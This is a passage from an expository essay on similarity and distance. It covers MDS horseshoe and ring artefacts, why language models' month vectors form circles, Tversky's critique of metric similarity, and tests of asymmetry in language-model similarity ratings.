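The parabola that Levelt and colleagues found for musical intervals may be a horseshoe. Plomp and Levelt (1966), in *Perception of Tonal Consonance*, describe the experiment, which used 15 intervals centred on 500 Hz, from a semitone (a frequency ratio of 15:16) to an octave plus a major third (2:5). Sixteen people without musical training each judged 35 of the 455 possible sets of three intervals, arranged so that every pair came up once per person. Each person did this once with pure tones and once with tones that had harmonics.

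Nonmetric MDS needed three dimensions for each set. Two were common to both sets, with correlations of 0.94. In the plane formed by these two dimensions, the intervals lay along a horseshoe in order of width, and Plomp and Levelt concluded that the plane represented only one underlying dimension, interval width.

In the full report of the same experiment, Levelt, Plomp and John van de Geer attributed the bend to certain intervals that serve listeners as reference points, according to *The 1.06 frequency ratio in the cochlea*. They also found that an ellipse fitted better than a parabola, although they could not see why a very narrow interval should resemble a very wide one. *The 1.06 frequency ratio in the cochlea* suggests that the curve should close because an octave sounds like a unison (two identical notes).

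Coordinates in a preliminary report make it possible to examine this idea. Levelt and Plomp (1966), in *Les dimensions dans la perception des intervalles musicaux*, printed the positions of all 15 intervals in three dimensions. For pure tones, these positions imply the following distances from the semitone:

| Interval | Difference between the tones (Hz) | Distance from the semitone |
|---|---|---|
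| 5:6 (minor third) | 91 | 1.09 |
| 3:4 (fourth) | 143 | 1.80 |
| 2:3 (fifth) | 200 | 1.69 |
| 3:5 (major sixth) | 250 | 2.00 |
| 8:15 (major seventh) | 301 | 2.08 |
| 1:2 (octave) | 333 | 1.86 |
| 4:9 (octave and a tone) | 385 | 1.82 |
| 2:5 (octave and a major third) | 429 | 1.64 |

The widest intervals come part of the way back towards the narrowest, and their distance from the narrowest keeps falling beyond the octave. If the octave's likeness to the unison were the reason, the octave would be the closest of the wide intervals, and the distance would grow again beyond it. The continued fall is what we would expect from a horseshoe with its ends turned in, like the row of seven items.

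I think a horseshoe is the more likely explanation, but a map can't settle the question. We could check the listeners' original choices to see whether they found very narrow intervals more like very wide ones than like moderately wide ones.

The evidence for another dimension is better than the evidence for the bend. For tones with harmonics, Plomp and Levelt found a direction on the map that correlated at 0.91 with the simplicity of the frequency ratio, after allowing for interval width. For pure tones, the best such direction reached only 0.22. This dimension corresponds to something the experimenters measured separately, and it disappears when they remove the harmonics, its likely physical cause, but nobody has shown either of these things for the bend.

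### Rings from data without structure

A horseshoe at least reflects a real order, but some MDS methods have an annular bias, a tendency to place points on a ring even when the data contain no ring or order. In *Beware of circles*, a note to a mailing list of hearing researchers, Giordano (2010) remarked that circular maps were common in similarity studies but warnings about this bias were rare.

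In *Artefactual Structure from Least Squares Multidimensional Scaling*, Hughes and Lowe (2002) demonstrated the bias with random data. They scattered 1,000 points evenly through a cube of 5, 10, 30 or 100 dimensions and used MDS to map them in two dimensions. One version of MDS minimised errors in the distances, and the other minimised errors in the squared distances. They ran each version from 50 starting positions and kept the best map. Fitting the distances gave a featureless disc, while fitting the squared distances gave a ring that was already clear at 10 dimensions and became sharper with more.

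The explanation starts from the fact that random points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Suppose that every pair should have the same squared distance, c. No flat map can achieve this for more than a few points, so the program looks for the least bad compromise. If the points spread evenly around the centre of a two-dimensional map, with variance σ² along each axis, a point at distance r from the centre can be in balance only when

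r² = c − 4σ²

(A point exactly at the centre is also in balance, but a small push moves it away.) The right-hand side is the same for every point, so all the points end up at the same distance from the centre. σ² is then half of r², so the radius is √(c/3), or about 0.58 times the target distance between each pair. Hughes and Lowe proved a general version of this. Its prediction for the variance of the map was 16 percent off at 5 dimensions but only 1.4 percent off at 100.

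Squared distances were an ordinary choice, since ALSCAL, the MDS program in the widely used statistics package SPSS, is based on them. Classical MDS also starts from squared distances, but it fits dot products with a different criterion. For a large random cloud, it would give a disc, as PCA does.

Nonmetric MDS is biased toward arranging points in a ring when the data have few distinct levels. Goodhill, Simmen and Willshaw (1995), in *An evaluation of the use of multidimensional scaling for understanding brain connectivity*, created points in known arrangements, reduced the distances between them to a few levels, and checked whether MDS could recover the arrangements. MDS strongly tended to produce rings whether or not the original arrangement was a ring.

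Goodhill and colleagues examined a well-known map of the monkey brain's visual areas, made from data on which areas connect to which. Other researchers had taken the map as evidence that visual processing divides into two streams. Goodhill's group concluded that the bias had affected the map and that it supported the two-stream view less than it seemed to.

Coarse ratings can have the same problem. If one person rates each pair once from 0 to 4, the table has only five levels and many ties. Ekman averaged the ratings of 31 observers, which gives many more levels, so the problem is much less likely in his data. A language model that always gives the same whole number for a pair is more like the single observer. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues averaged ten ratings per pair, which helps only to the extent that the ten differ.

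Annular bias alone would not put the colours in the order of the spectrum. It also usually leaves a poor fit, because it arises when the data can't fit on a plane. Ekman's map fits well, with a stress of about 0.03.

### Why the months form a circle

Language models' vectors for the months form a ring in calendar order, and so do those for the days of the week. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute the rings to how often the words occur near each other. This is a simpler explanation than that the models have worked out that time is cyclic.

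They proved it for word embeddings, which are simpler than language models. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned entirely from counts of which words occur close together. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur in the same stretch of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The theory uses this table:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry in the table is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they occur together twice as often. An earlier paper by Karkada and others showed that the vectors learned by such methods are the table's leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Classical MDS computes its coordinates the same way in its last step. A plot of word embeddings is therefore much like a classical MDS map that uses co-occurrence as the measure of similarity.

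Karkada and colleagues then assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. So January and March should have the same entry as June and August. They find that this describes Wikipedia well. When it holds for a cycle of evenly spaced items, the eigenvectors must be sine and cosine waves.

The days of the week make a simple example. Give each day a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to the days before and after it, and 0 to the rest. (These are made-up values.) Number the days from 0 to 6, and let vⱼ = cos(2πkj/7) be a wave that goes through k full cycles in a week. Multiplying the table by this wave adds to each day's value half the values of its two neighbours:

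vⱼ + ½(vⱼ₋₁ + vⱼ₊₁) = (1 + cos(2πk/7)) vⱼ

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues come in pairs. They are 1.62 for one cycle a week, 0.78 for two and 0.10 for three. Centring removes only the constant wave (k = 0). The first pair accounts for 65 percent of the remaining variance, and plotting its sine against its cosine gives seven evenly spaced points on a circle, in the order of the week.

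The week is circular in this data only because Sunday is as similar to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. If we set the similarity between Sunday and Monday to 0 and change nothing else, we get the earlier row of seven items. The table compares the two cases.

| | Closed week | Open week |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first two components | 65% | 61% |
| First three eigenvalues | 1.62, 1.62, 0.78 | 1.71, 1.43, 1.00 |
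| Sunday to Monday, on the plot | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Monday to Thursday, on the plot | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Sunday to Monday, in the full space | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Monday to Thursday, in the full space | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The distance between Sunday and Monday in the full space can show whether the days form a closed ring. The share of variance in the first two components is nearly the same whether or not they do.

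Karkada and colleagues also worked out the case of a sequence that does not return to its start, such as the years of history. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between two years, the vectors for the years follow sine and cosine waves that do not complete a whole number of cycles, and the first two components give an open curve. This is the horseshoe of Diaconis and colleagues, with the same kernel and the same form of eigenvalues, which shrink as the waves get faster. A bend in a model's vectors for the years therefore does not show that the model represents history as cyclic, because a line of years with this kind of co-occurrence would give the same picture.

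The faster waves also explain why such curves often look rippled in three dimensions. They help explain why a linear probe can predict a year or a latitude from activations, too. Adding up waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. A probe can therefore predict dates accurately even if the model has learned nothing about time beyond which words go together.

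### Removing the months from each other's company

If the circle came from how often the months occur with one another, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tried this with a table of 25,000 words from English Wikipedia. They deleted every entry for a pair of months and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Their similarities even came close to the values that the researchers had deleted. (They left out May, presumably because it is also a common verb.)

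Their explanation is that many other words vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January therefore have similar vectors because they occur with the same winter words, even if they never occur with each other. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not restore it.

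Embeddings with one dimension for every word would reproduce the table exactly, including the deleted entries. With only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, they keep only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern is one of them. In the mathematical model, this pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, whereas deleting the pairs of months always changes the same 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion therefore has little effect.

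This is good evidence about word embeddings but less direct evidence about language models. The shapes the theory predicts match the activations of large language models for both months and years, but the deletion experiment used a table of word counts. A full test would require training a language model on text without sentences that mention two months, which Karkada and colleagues did not do.

Language models also use context, which the theory leaves out. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the ring of months became more circular from layer to layer. Co-occurrence counts can explain the model's initial representation of the months, but not how the ring becomes more circular as the model processes a sentence.

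Even if the explanation is right, the ring of months is not an artefact, because the months recur, writers' habits reflect this, and a model that learns those habits acquires a ring. The explanation doesn't require the model to have a concept of cyclic time or a mechanism for calculating with dates. A model may also use its ring of days to do arithmetic, but only experiments that change the activations can show this.

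The same reasoning may apply to colour names. Karkada and colleagues mention hue as a likely case, and people blind from birth can learn much of the colour circle from language. Nobody seems to have checked whether the co-occurrence of two colour words depends only on the distance between their hues, as the theory requires.

### Checking a circle

The order of the items is the easiest thing to check. The seven days of the week can go round a circle in 360 orders, if we ignore the starting point and the direction. A ring that came from annular bias would have a 1 in 360 chance of putting the days in the right order. For the twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

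The right order is more likely to appear by chance if the researcher has searched for the ring. Ten principal components can be paired in 45 ways. If each of the 45 plots had an independent one-in-360 chance of showing the right order, at least one would show it about 12 percent of the time. The right order also doesn't rule out a horseshoe, because the days follow each other in the same order along a horseshoe as around a ring.

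Averaging the data beforehand can make the order almost worthless as evidence. Some analysts replace each similarity with the mean for all pairs that are equally far apart in the sequence, averaging along the sub-diagonals of the table. For a cycle, this forces the eigenvectors to be sines and cosines whatever the data were. Suppose a table of the seven days is filled with random similarities and then averaged this way. Only three numbers remain, for days that are one, two and three steps apart. The leading pair of components will always form a perfectly regular ring, which steps through the week one, two or three days at a time. These are equally likely by symmetry, so random data will give the days in the right order one time in three.

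For a sequence with two ends, averaging has a similar but less exact effect. It makes the curve regular but doesn't determine how many items make up one turn. In the pitch helix from GPT-3's ratings, for example, much of the smoothness comes from averaging, but the turn of 12 semitones must come from the ratings.

A ring differs from a horseshoe in that its ends meet, which should be tested on the original distances. If the months form a ring, December should be about as close to January as other neighbouring months are to each other. Ekman's colours pass this test only in part, because the purples between violet and red are missing.

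Looking beyond two dimensions also helps, because an ideal ring has eigenvalues in equal pairs, while those of an open curve decrease one by one. A third component can also show that an apparent ring is a helix seen from the end, as the notes of the scale would appear if only chroma were plotted. But extra components don't necessarily represent extra variables. In the closed week, the third and fourth components contain 31 percent of the variance, yet they add no information to the first ring because they only arrange the same days in a second ring, on which neighbouring points are three days apart.

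New items are a stricter test of a map than the items that produced it. If the gap in Ekman's ring is where the purples belong, an added purple should fall there. If a model's ring of months represents the time of year, "ski" should fall near the winter months when projected onto the same plane. It also makes sense to choose the plane with one set of sentences and test it with another, especially after searching through many planes.

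Independent knowledge can serve the same purpose. Meila and Zhang show 50,000 configurations of an ethanol molecule that form a torus. The torus is believable because two parts of the molecule are known to rotate, each through a full circle. Their plot also has sharp corners, which come from the mapping algorithm.

Finally, the researcher can run the same procedure on data that should not give a ring. For ratings, the researcher can shuffle the table before any averaging, scale it again, and repeat this many times. For activations, seven unrelated nouns would test whether the method itself produces rings. Their vectors should be about equally far apart, so any two components should hold about a third of the variance instead of 65 percent. The words "one" to "seven" have an order but no cycle, so they would test for horseshoes.

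A ring of months that passed all these tests could still come from word co-occurrence alone. A researcher could find out how much a language model has added by computing embeddings from co-occurrence counts in similar text and comparing the two rings. If they match, down to the uneven spacing of the months, co-occurrence is enough to explain the model's ring.

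## Can distance represent similarity at all?

Anyone who represents similarities as points on a ring, horseshoe or helix assumes that similarity behaves like distance. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's judgements of similarity often do not. His objection also applies to a language model's answers about similarity, but not to the distances between its activations, which researchers compute with a formula that follows the rules of distance.

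### The rules of distance

Every distance obeys three rules, the metric axioms.

| Axiom | For any objects a, b and c | What it implies about similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimality | d(a,a) = 0, and d(a,b) > 0 if a and b differ | Everything is equally similar to itself, and less similar to anything else |
| Symmetry | d(a,b) = d(b,a) | a is as similar to b as b is to a |
| Triangle inequality | d(a,b) + d(b,c) ≥ d(a,c) | If a is very similar to b, and b to c, then a and c cannot be very dissimilar |

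Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned all three. People answer "same" more often for some pairs of identical stimuli than for others, which conflicts with minimality if the rate of "same" answers measures similarity. Similarity also seems asymmetric, since we say that an ellipse is like a circle or that a son resembles his father, but rarely the reverse. Tversky adapted an example from William James to challenge the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar.

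People are probably thinking of geography in one comparison and politics in the other. The map still fails, because it has to show all three distances at once.

Satisfying the axioms proves very little, however. If every two different objects are 1 apart, all three axioms hold, but the distances don't show which objects are alike. Rank-order data cannot even violate the triangle inequality, because adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity removes any violation without changing the order.

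### What the ranks must show

In *Foundations of Multidimensional Scaling* (1968), Richard Beals, David Krantz and Tversky asked what conditions the order of people's dissimilarity judgments must meet to justify a spatial model. They used measurement theory, in which researchers start from observable comparisons and prove which numerical descriptions those comparisons allow.

The usual spatial models make two assumptions about items that vary on known attributes, such as rectangles of different widths and heights. Intradimensional subtractivity means that the contribution of each attribute depends only on the difference between the items' positions on a scale for that attribute. Interdimensional additivity means that the contributions of the attributes add up, apart from a final monotonic transformation. Both have consequences that can be checked in the ranks, without drawing a map:

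- If three rectangles differ only in width, the narrowest and the widest must be more dissimilar than either is to the middle one.
- If two rectangles have the same height, it must not matter which height that is.
- If one difference in width outweighs another when both come with the same difference in height, it must do so whatever the difference in height is.

These models also require straight lines along which distances add up. If b lies between a and c on such a line, the distance from a to c is the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Tversky later called this segmental additivity.

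Low stress does not establish any of these conditions. Suppose people judge a narrow and a wide rectangle to be 1 apart when both are short but 1.5 apart when both are tall. Suppose they also judge short and tall rectangles to be 1.03 apart when the widths match and 1.60 apart when the widths differ. The four rectangles then form a trapezium in the plane with zero stress. But the effect of width depends on height, which violates the second condition, so the map's axes cannot be width and height even though its distances are accurate.

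Stress can also be low because the analyst removed evidence against a distance model before fitting the map. For example, averaging the two confusion rates for the Morse signals B and D gives 46.5 percent, and a map could fit that average perfectly and still miss each original rate by 15.5 points. Dropping the rates for a signal paired with itself also hides violations of minimality.

Itamar Gati and Tversky tested the conditions directly in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, asking 244 school and university students to judge the similarity of forms and figures. Qualitative attributes behaved as if they were curved relative to quantitative ones, which violates subtractivity. Differences in quantitative attributes also magnified differences in qualitative ones, which violates additivity.

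### North Korea and China

Tversky's best-known experiment tested whether similarity is symmetric, using 21 pairs of countries. He chose pairs in which one country was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico, or Belgium and Luxembourg. A large majority of 69 Israeli students agreed with his choice of the more prominent country in all but one pair. Another 69 chose between the phrases "country a is similar to country b" and "country b is similar to country a". In all 21 pairs, most put the less prominent country first. For instance, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 preferred the reverse.

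A preference between phrases might be only a habit of speech, so Tversky also collected ratings. Two groups of 77 students rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. For example, one group rated "the degree to which the USSR is similar to Poland", while the other rated how similar Poland is to the USSR. On average, similarity ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01). Two further groups of 23 rated difference, and their ratings were higher when the more prominent country came first.

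The asymmetry is reliable but not large. Tversky computed an asymmetry score for each of the 154 students, and the average was positive with t(153) = 2.99, which puts it only about a quarter of a standard deviation above zero. If the scores were roughly normal, about 40 percent of students would have scored below zero. Some of this spread arises because each student rated different pairs in each direction.

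The asymmetry also appears when people aren't asked to judge similarity. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a screen for about a millisecond each and asked 32 people whether the letters were the same. One letter in each pair was a standard that the participants knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1 percent of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 percent of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

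In Rothkopf's Morse data, Tversky compared the two orders for 555 pairs of signals of different length. Listeners confused the signals more often when the shorter came first in 336 pairs, and when the longer came first in 181. This is weaker support for his theory, because neither signal served as a standard and Tversky had to infer from the results that listeners compare the first signal with the second. Even so, averaging the two orders discards a systematic difference.

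Tversky did not reject symmetry altogether. He thought that it held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in many others.

### The contrast model

Tversky proposed to replace distance with a comparison of features. If A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here f measures how salient a set of features is, A∩B contains the features that both objects have, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more and depend on the task.

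Suppose f counts strokes. The letter E has four strokes and F has three, all of which E shares. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 − 0 = 2.2. The model therefore makes F more similar to E than E is to F, which is the direction Tversky and Cohen found. It also violates minimality, because E's similarity to itself is 4 and F's is 3.

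The asymmetry comes from making α larger than β. Tversky reasoned that a person judging how similar a is to b focuses on a, so a's own features count for more. If the question is how similar a and b are to each other, α and β should be equal and the asymmetry should disappear.

Shared features also affect similarity. In a spatial model, giving two objects the same value on a new attribute adds a difference of zero, so the distance between them stays the same. In the contrast model, it adds a common feature and makes them more similar, which is what Gati and Tversky found.

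### A symmetric space with something added

Defenders of spatial models replied that asymmetric judgements can come from a symmetric space. The strongest evidence for this is in Tversky's own formula. If the salience of separate features adds up, subtracting S(b,a) from S(a,b) gives

S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)(f(B) − f(A))

The shared features cancel, leaving the difference between two numbers, one for each object. The contrast model is therefore equivalent to a symmetric similarity plus an adjustment for each object. For the two letters, the symmetric part is 2.5, and the adjustment is 0.3 in one direction and −0.3 in the other.

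In 1991, Robert Nosofsky argued for treating asymmetry as a bias attached to single items, which might reflect how salient or familiar each one is, while the similarity between them stays symmetric. Pothos and Trueblood (2015), in *Structured representations in a quantum probability model of similarity*, describe his solution as multiplying similarity by a parameter that can differ with the direction of comparison. They object that the asymmetry should emerge from the model's structure instead of being added by hand.

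Giving each item a bias is much more restrictive than giving each pair its own parameter. The objection would be decisive against a model with a parameter for each pair, because such a model could fit any asymmetry. The 36 Morse signals have 630 pairs but would need only 35 adjustable biases. Item biases also imply that if reversing a and b raises their rating by 1 point, and reversing b and c raises theirs by 2, then reversing a and c should raise theirs by 3. Data that broke this rule would count against Nosofsky's model and also against the contrast model with additive features.

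Carol Krumhansl had offered a different source for the item's number in 1978. In her distance-density model, the dissimilarity of a to b is

d(a,b) + uρ(a) + vρ(b)

where ρ is the density of other points around each item, and u and v are weights. Two items in a crowded region seem less alike than two items equally far apart in an empty one. If u is larger than v, the model yields Tversky's result so long as prominent countries lie in more crowded regions.

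Experimenters can manipulate density, unlike a free bias. In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, Bokeria (2023) varied the density of new stimuli along one dimension, collected similarity judgements, and found no support for the basic prediction that density affects similarity. One result from one kind of stimulus does not refute the model, but it leaves bias as the better-supported reply.

A symmetric space can also produce asymmetric responses because of how people choose an answer. Tversky noted that "leopard" makes people think of "tiger" more often than "tiger" makes them think of "leopard". Suppose three items lie in a row, with a similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.1 between the two ends. If people choose each response in proportion to its similarity to the item they are shown, they respond to an end item with the middle one with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent. When shown the middle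 item, they respond with that end item with probability 0.5/1, or 50 percent. The similarities are symmetric, but the probabilities differ because the middle item has two close neighbours and each end item has only one.

Pothos and Trueblood describe a geometric model whose structure produces the asymmetry. It uses the rules of probability from quantum theory, without the physics. Each country is a subspace instead of a point, with more dimensions for countries that people know more about. A person's state of mind is a vector. Similarity is the squared length of this vector after projecting it onto the first country's subspace and then onto the second's.

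In this model, North Korea is a line, China is a plane, and the starting vector is equally close to both. Projecting from the line onto the plane shortens the vector as little as the angle between them allows. Projecting from the plane onto the line usually shortens it more, because the vector may lie in a part of the plane far from the line. Less shortening means greater similarity, so North Korea is at least as similar to China as China is to North Korea. The model is still geometric, but similarity is no longer the distance between two points.

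### The triangle inequality

Biases explain violations of symmetry and minimality fairly well, so the triangle inequality remains to be tested. Ranks alone cannot violate it, so a test needs a further assumption. Tversky and Gati used segmental additivity as that assumption in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (1982).

Consider four house plants:

| Plant | Leaves | Pot |
|---|---|---|
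| A | short | small |
| M | medium | medium |
| B | long | small |
| C | long | large |

Suppose differences in leaf length add up, so that the step from short to long equals the step from short to medium plus the step from medium to long, and the same is true of pots. By the triangle inequality, A and M can differ by at most the first step in leaves plus the first step in pots, and M and C by at most the remaining step in each. These two dissimilarities therefore sum to at most the whole change in leaves plus the whole change in pots, which is the dissimilarity of A and B plus that of B and C.

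So if the assumptions hold, people will not judge A and M more dissimilar than A and B, and also M and C more dissimilar than B and C. If they do, at least one assumption is false. This test uses only the rank order of the judged dissimilarities.

Tversky and Gati expected this violation. They thought that an exact match on one attribute, such as the small pots of A and B, makes two objects seem especially alike, and they called this the coincidence hypothesis. Their studies of plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms supported it. All these stimuli have separable attributes, which people can easily attend to one at a time, so the result may not extend to colours.

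The violation shows only that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity cannot both hold. The triangle inequality could still hold if distances did not add up along a line, for example because they had an upper limit. But distances in a Euclidean space do add up along a straight line, so an ordinary MDS map would still not fit the data. Adding Krumhansl's density term might fix this, since M is in the middle and so has the most neighbours, but Bokeria's result makes that option less attractive.

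A set of similarities can also satisfy all three axioms and still not fit in a Euclidean space. For example, one item could be at distance 1 from each of three others, which are all 2 apart. Every triangle inequality holds, but in a Euclidean space the first item would have to be halfway between each pair of the others, which is impossible in any number of dimensions. Three points that are at distance 1 from a centre and equally far from one another can be at most about 1.73 apart.

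*The limited place in cognitive space* (Hahn and Hodgetts, 2022) showed that spatial models can fail even on a simple set of items if the relations between neighbours are of the wrong kind. The version published in 2025 under the same title used an alternative model of similarity to build stimuli whose predicted similarities could not simply be embedded in Euclidean space. The spatial model distorted both these predictions and the similarities that human observers perceived. Because the stimuli were designed to be difficult for spatial models, the study shows that such models can fail but does not measure how often they fail with ordinary stimuli. It gives little reason to doubt spatial models of hue, where a two-dimensional map fits well.

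### What activations cannot show

The Euclidean distance between two activations satisfies every metric axiom whatever the model has learned, as it would for random vectors. Cosine dissimilarity (1 minus the cosine similarity) is also symmetric by definition, but it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have dissimilarities of 0.29 between neighbors and 1 between the outer two, and 0.29 + 0.29 is less than 1. This violation comes from the formula, so we can't learn anything about the model from it either. Using the angle itself instead of its cosine removes the violation.

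Researchers usually record each item's activation separately, so the order of the items can't affect it. But when a model compares two countries, both names are in the prompt. Most language models process text from left to right, so in "North Korea is similar to China" the activation for China can depend on North Korea, but not the other way round. The model's comparisons can therefore be asymmetric even though the distances between separately recorded activations are symmetric.

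*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that Tversky's criticisms bear on what vectors in AI systems can represent. It applies them to analogies, which researchers often model as a parallelogram in which the step from "man" to "king", added to "woman", should lead to "queen". Joshua Peterson and others found in 2020 that simpler rules, such as choosing a word similar to "woman", predicted people's completions better than the parallelogram did.

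*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) revisits those problems with completions from six language models, which people judged alongside human ones. The results favour the parallelogram. The earlier failure may have had more to do with the analogies that people happened to produce than with the geometry. Nosofsky defended symmetric similarity in the same way.

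### Asking a model in both orders

Testing a model for asymmetry requires its responses. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the country experiment with eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They used three wordings and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), which gave 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature. In each, the model rated all 21 pairs from 0 to 20, with the two orders of a pair in separate prompts. The researchers also put both orders into a single prompt, where they expected equal ratings.

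Uprety and colleagues report nine combinations of model and settings, but list only eight, in which ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first and the single prompt gave no significant difference. The list includes GPT-4 with Tversky's wording at a temperature of 0.5, and Llama 3 8B twice with another wording. They conclude that these two models match people under those settings, though most combinations showed no significant asymmetry.

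The evidence is weaker than even that conclusion suggests. With 96 tests at the 5 percent level, about five should be significant by chance. Chance alone would also typically produce a smallest p-value near 0.01, and the smallest on the list is 0.017. If the models' asymmetry were as consistent across pairs as the students' was, most of the 96 tests should have been significant. Three of the eight listed results also came from the wording "how similar are A and B", for which Tversky's theory predicts no asymmetry.

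The experiment is therefore better evidence against the human effect in these models than for it. The models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with recent ones. Three of them, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, always gave equal ratings when one prompt contained both orders. This suggests that they followed the convention that similarity is mutual or copied their first answer, and neither behavior would show whether the underlying representation is symmetric.

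Instead of collecting ratings, a researcher could compare the probabilities a model assigns to "North Korea is similar to China" and "China is similar to North Korea". But models also have word-order preferences that need not involve similarity. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) measures such preferences for pairs of words by scoring both orders in several contexts, and compares them with counts from large collections of text in eight languages. A test of similarity would need a comparable baseline for word order, such as the probabilities of "North Korea and China" and "China and North Korea".

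Another problem with probabilities is that each token's probability depends on the tokens it competes with. To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation with a vector for every token, applies an exponential, and divides each result by their sum. So symmetric similarities can give asymmetric probabilities, as with the three items in a row.

Ratings can also depend on position. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had models score the similarity of documents that differed in one sentence. Some models gave lower scores when the difference came earlier in the document, although the change in meaning was the same. Whichever country comes first in a comparison might likewise get more weight simply because of its position.

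Rewording the question would test whether the asymmetry depends on which country is the subject of the comparison, as Tversky thought, or on which country is named first. North Korea is the subject of both "How similar is North Korea to China?" and "How similar to China is North Korea?", but the second question names China first. The two questions should get the same rating if the asymmetry depends on the subject, and different ratings if it depends on the order.

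Choices can test whether similarity is symmetric without a rating scale. Suppose a model chooses B over C as more similar to A, C over A as more similar to B, and A over B as more similar to C. If distances were symmetric, AB would be shorter than AC, AC shorter than BC, and BC shorter than AB, which is impossible. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) develops an index of how well a set of judgements meets the conditions for symmetry, which researchers can use before fitting a map. Random choices would produce an impossible cycle in a quarter of triples, which gives a baseline for noise.

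*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares human choices of this kind with choices that language models state and choices that researchers compute from the models' representations. Choices computed from a symmetric distance can never form a cycle, so only the stated choices can test symmetry.

If a model's ratings were asymmetric, the next step would be to check whether the asymmetries add up as Nosofsky's biases require. For three countries, with each pair rated in both orders, the effect of reversing the first and third should equal the effect of reversing the first and second plus the effect of reversing the second and third. If it does, a symmetric map plus one number for each country is enough to describe the ratings. If the two differ by more than repeated ratings vary, adding such biases to the map cannot account for the ratings.

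## Which distance should be measured?

Even when a distance can represent similarity, researchers have to choose a formula for it, and the choice can change which items count as close. Psychologists could compare formulas by how well they fitted people's similarity judgements. Activations don't include such judgements, so researchers need another reason to prefer one formula.

### City blocks and straight lines

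Suppose two stimuli differ by 3 units on one dimension and by 4 on another. The Minkowski family of distances combines such differences as follows:

d = ( Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^r )^(1/r)

With r = 1, the distance is 3 + 4 = 7. This is city-block distance, the length of a walk between two corners on a grid of streets. With r = 2, it is √(9 + 16) = 5, the ordinary Euclidean distance. Higher values of r give more weight to the larger difference, and as r grows without limit, the distance approaches 4, the larger difference.

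Psychologists came to link the value of r to the kind of dimension. People can attend to separable dimensions, such as the size and orientation of a shape, one at a time. They find this hard with integral dimensions, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, which they perceive as a whole. Fred Attneave argued in 1950 that people add up the differences on separate attributes. Shepard in 1964 and Wendell Garner in 1974 developed the distinction between separable and integral dimensions. By the time Nosofsky wrote *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), most researchers used r = 1 for separable dimensions and r = 2 for integral ones.

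The link makes sense because city-block distance depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes until one runs through both stimuli, the city-block distance drops from 7 to 5, while the Euclidean distance stays at 5. Adding up differences therefore requires a particular set of axes, which people have for size and orientation but may not have for brightness and saturation.

To find out which kind of dimension they are dealing with, researchers can run MDS with several values of r and see which gives the lowest stress. In two dimensions, however, they can't use stress to tell whether people add the differences or notice only the larger one, unless they already know the axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces the two differences with their sum and the gap between them, apart from a constant scale factor. For the differences above, the sum is 7 and the gap is 1, so the larger number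 is 7, the same distance that adding the original differences gives. The same is true of any pair, so a map based on adding the differences fits exactly as well as a turned map based on the larger difference.

The formula also assumes that the dimensions do not interact, which researchers can check before using it. *Processing bimodal stimuli* (2013) describes a scaling study of bars that varied in colour and orientation. The map needed five dimensions, two for orientation and three for colour. The difference between two orientations seemed the same whether both bars were blue or both were yellow, as the assumption requires.

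### How similarity falls with distance

A second formula has to turn distance into a response, such as a confusion or a rating. In 1987 Shepard proposed one for generalisation, the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a known one. In his formula, generalisation falls exponentially with distance, so each extra unit of distance reduces it by the same proportion.

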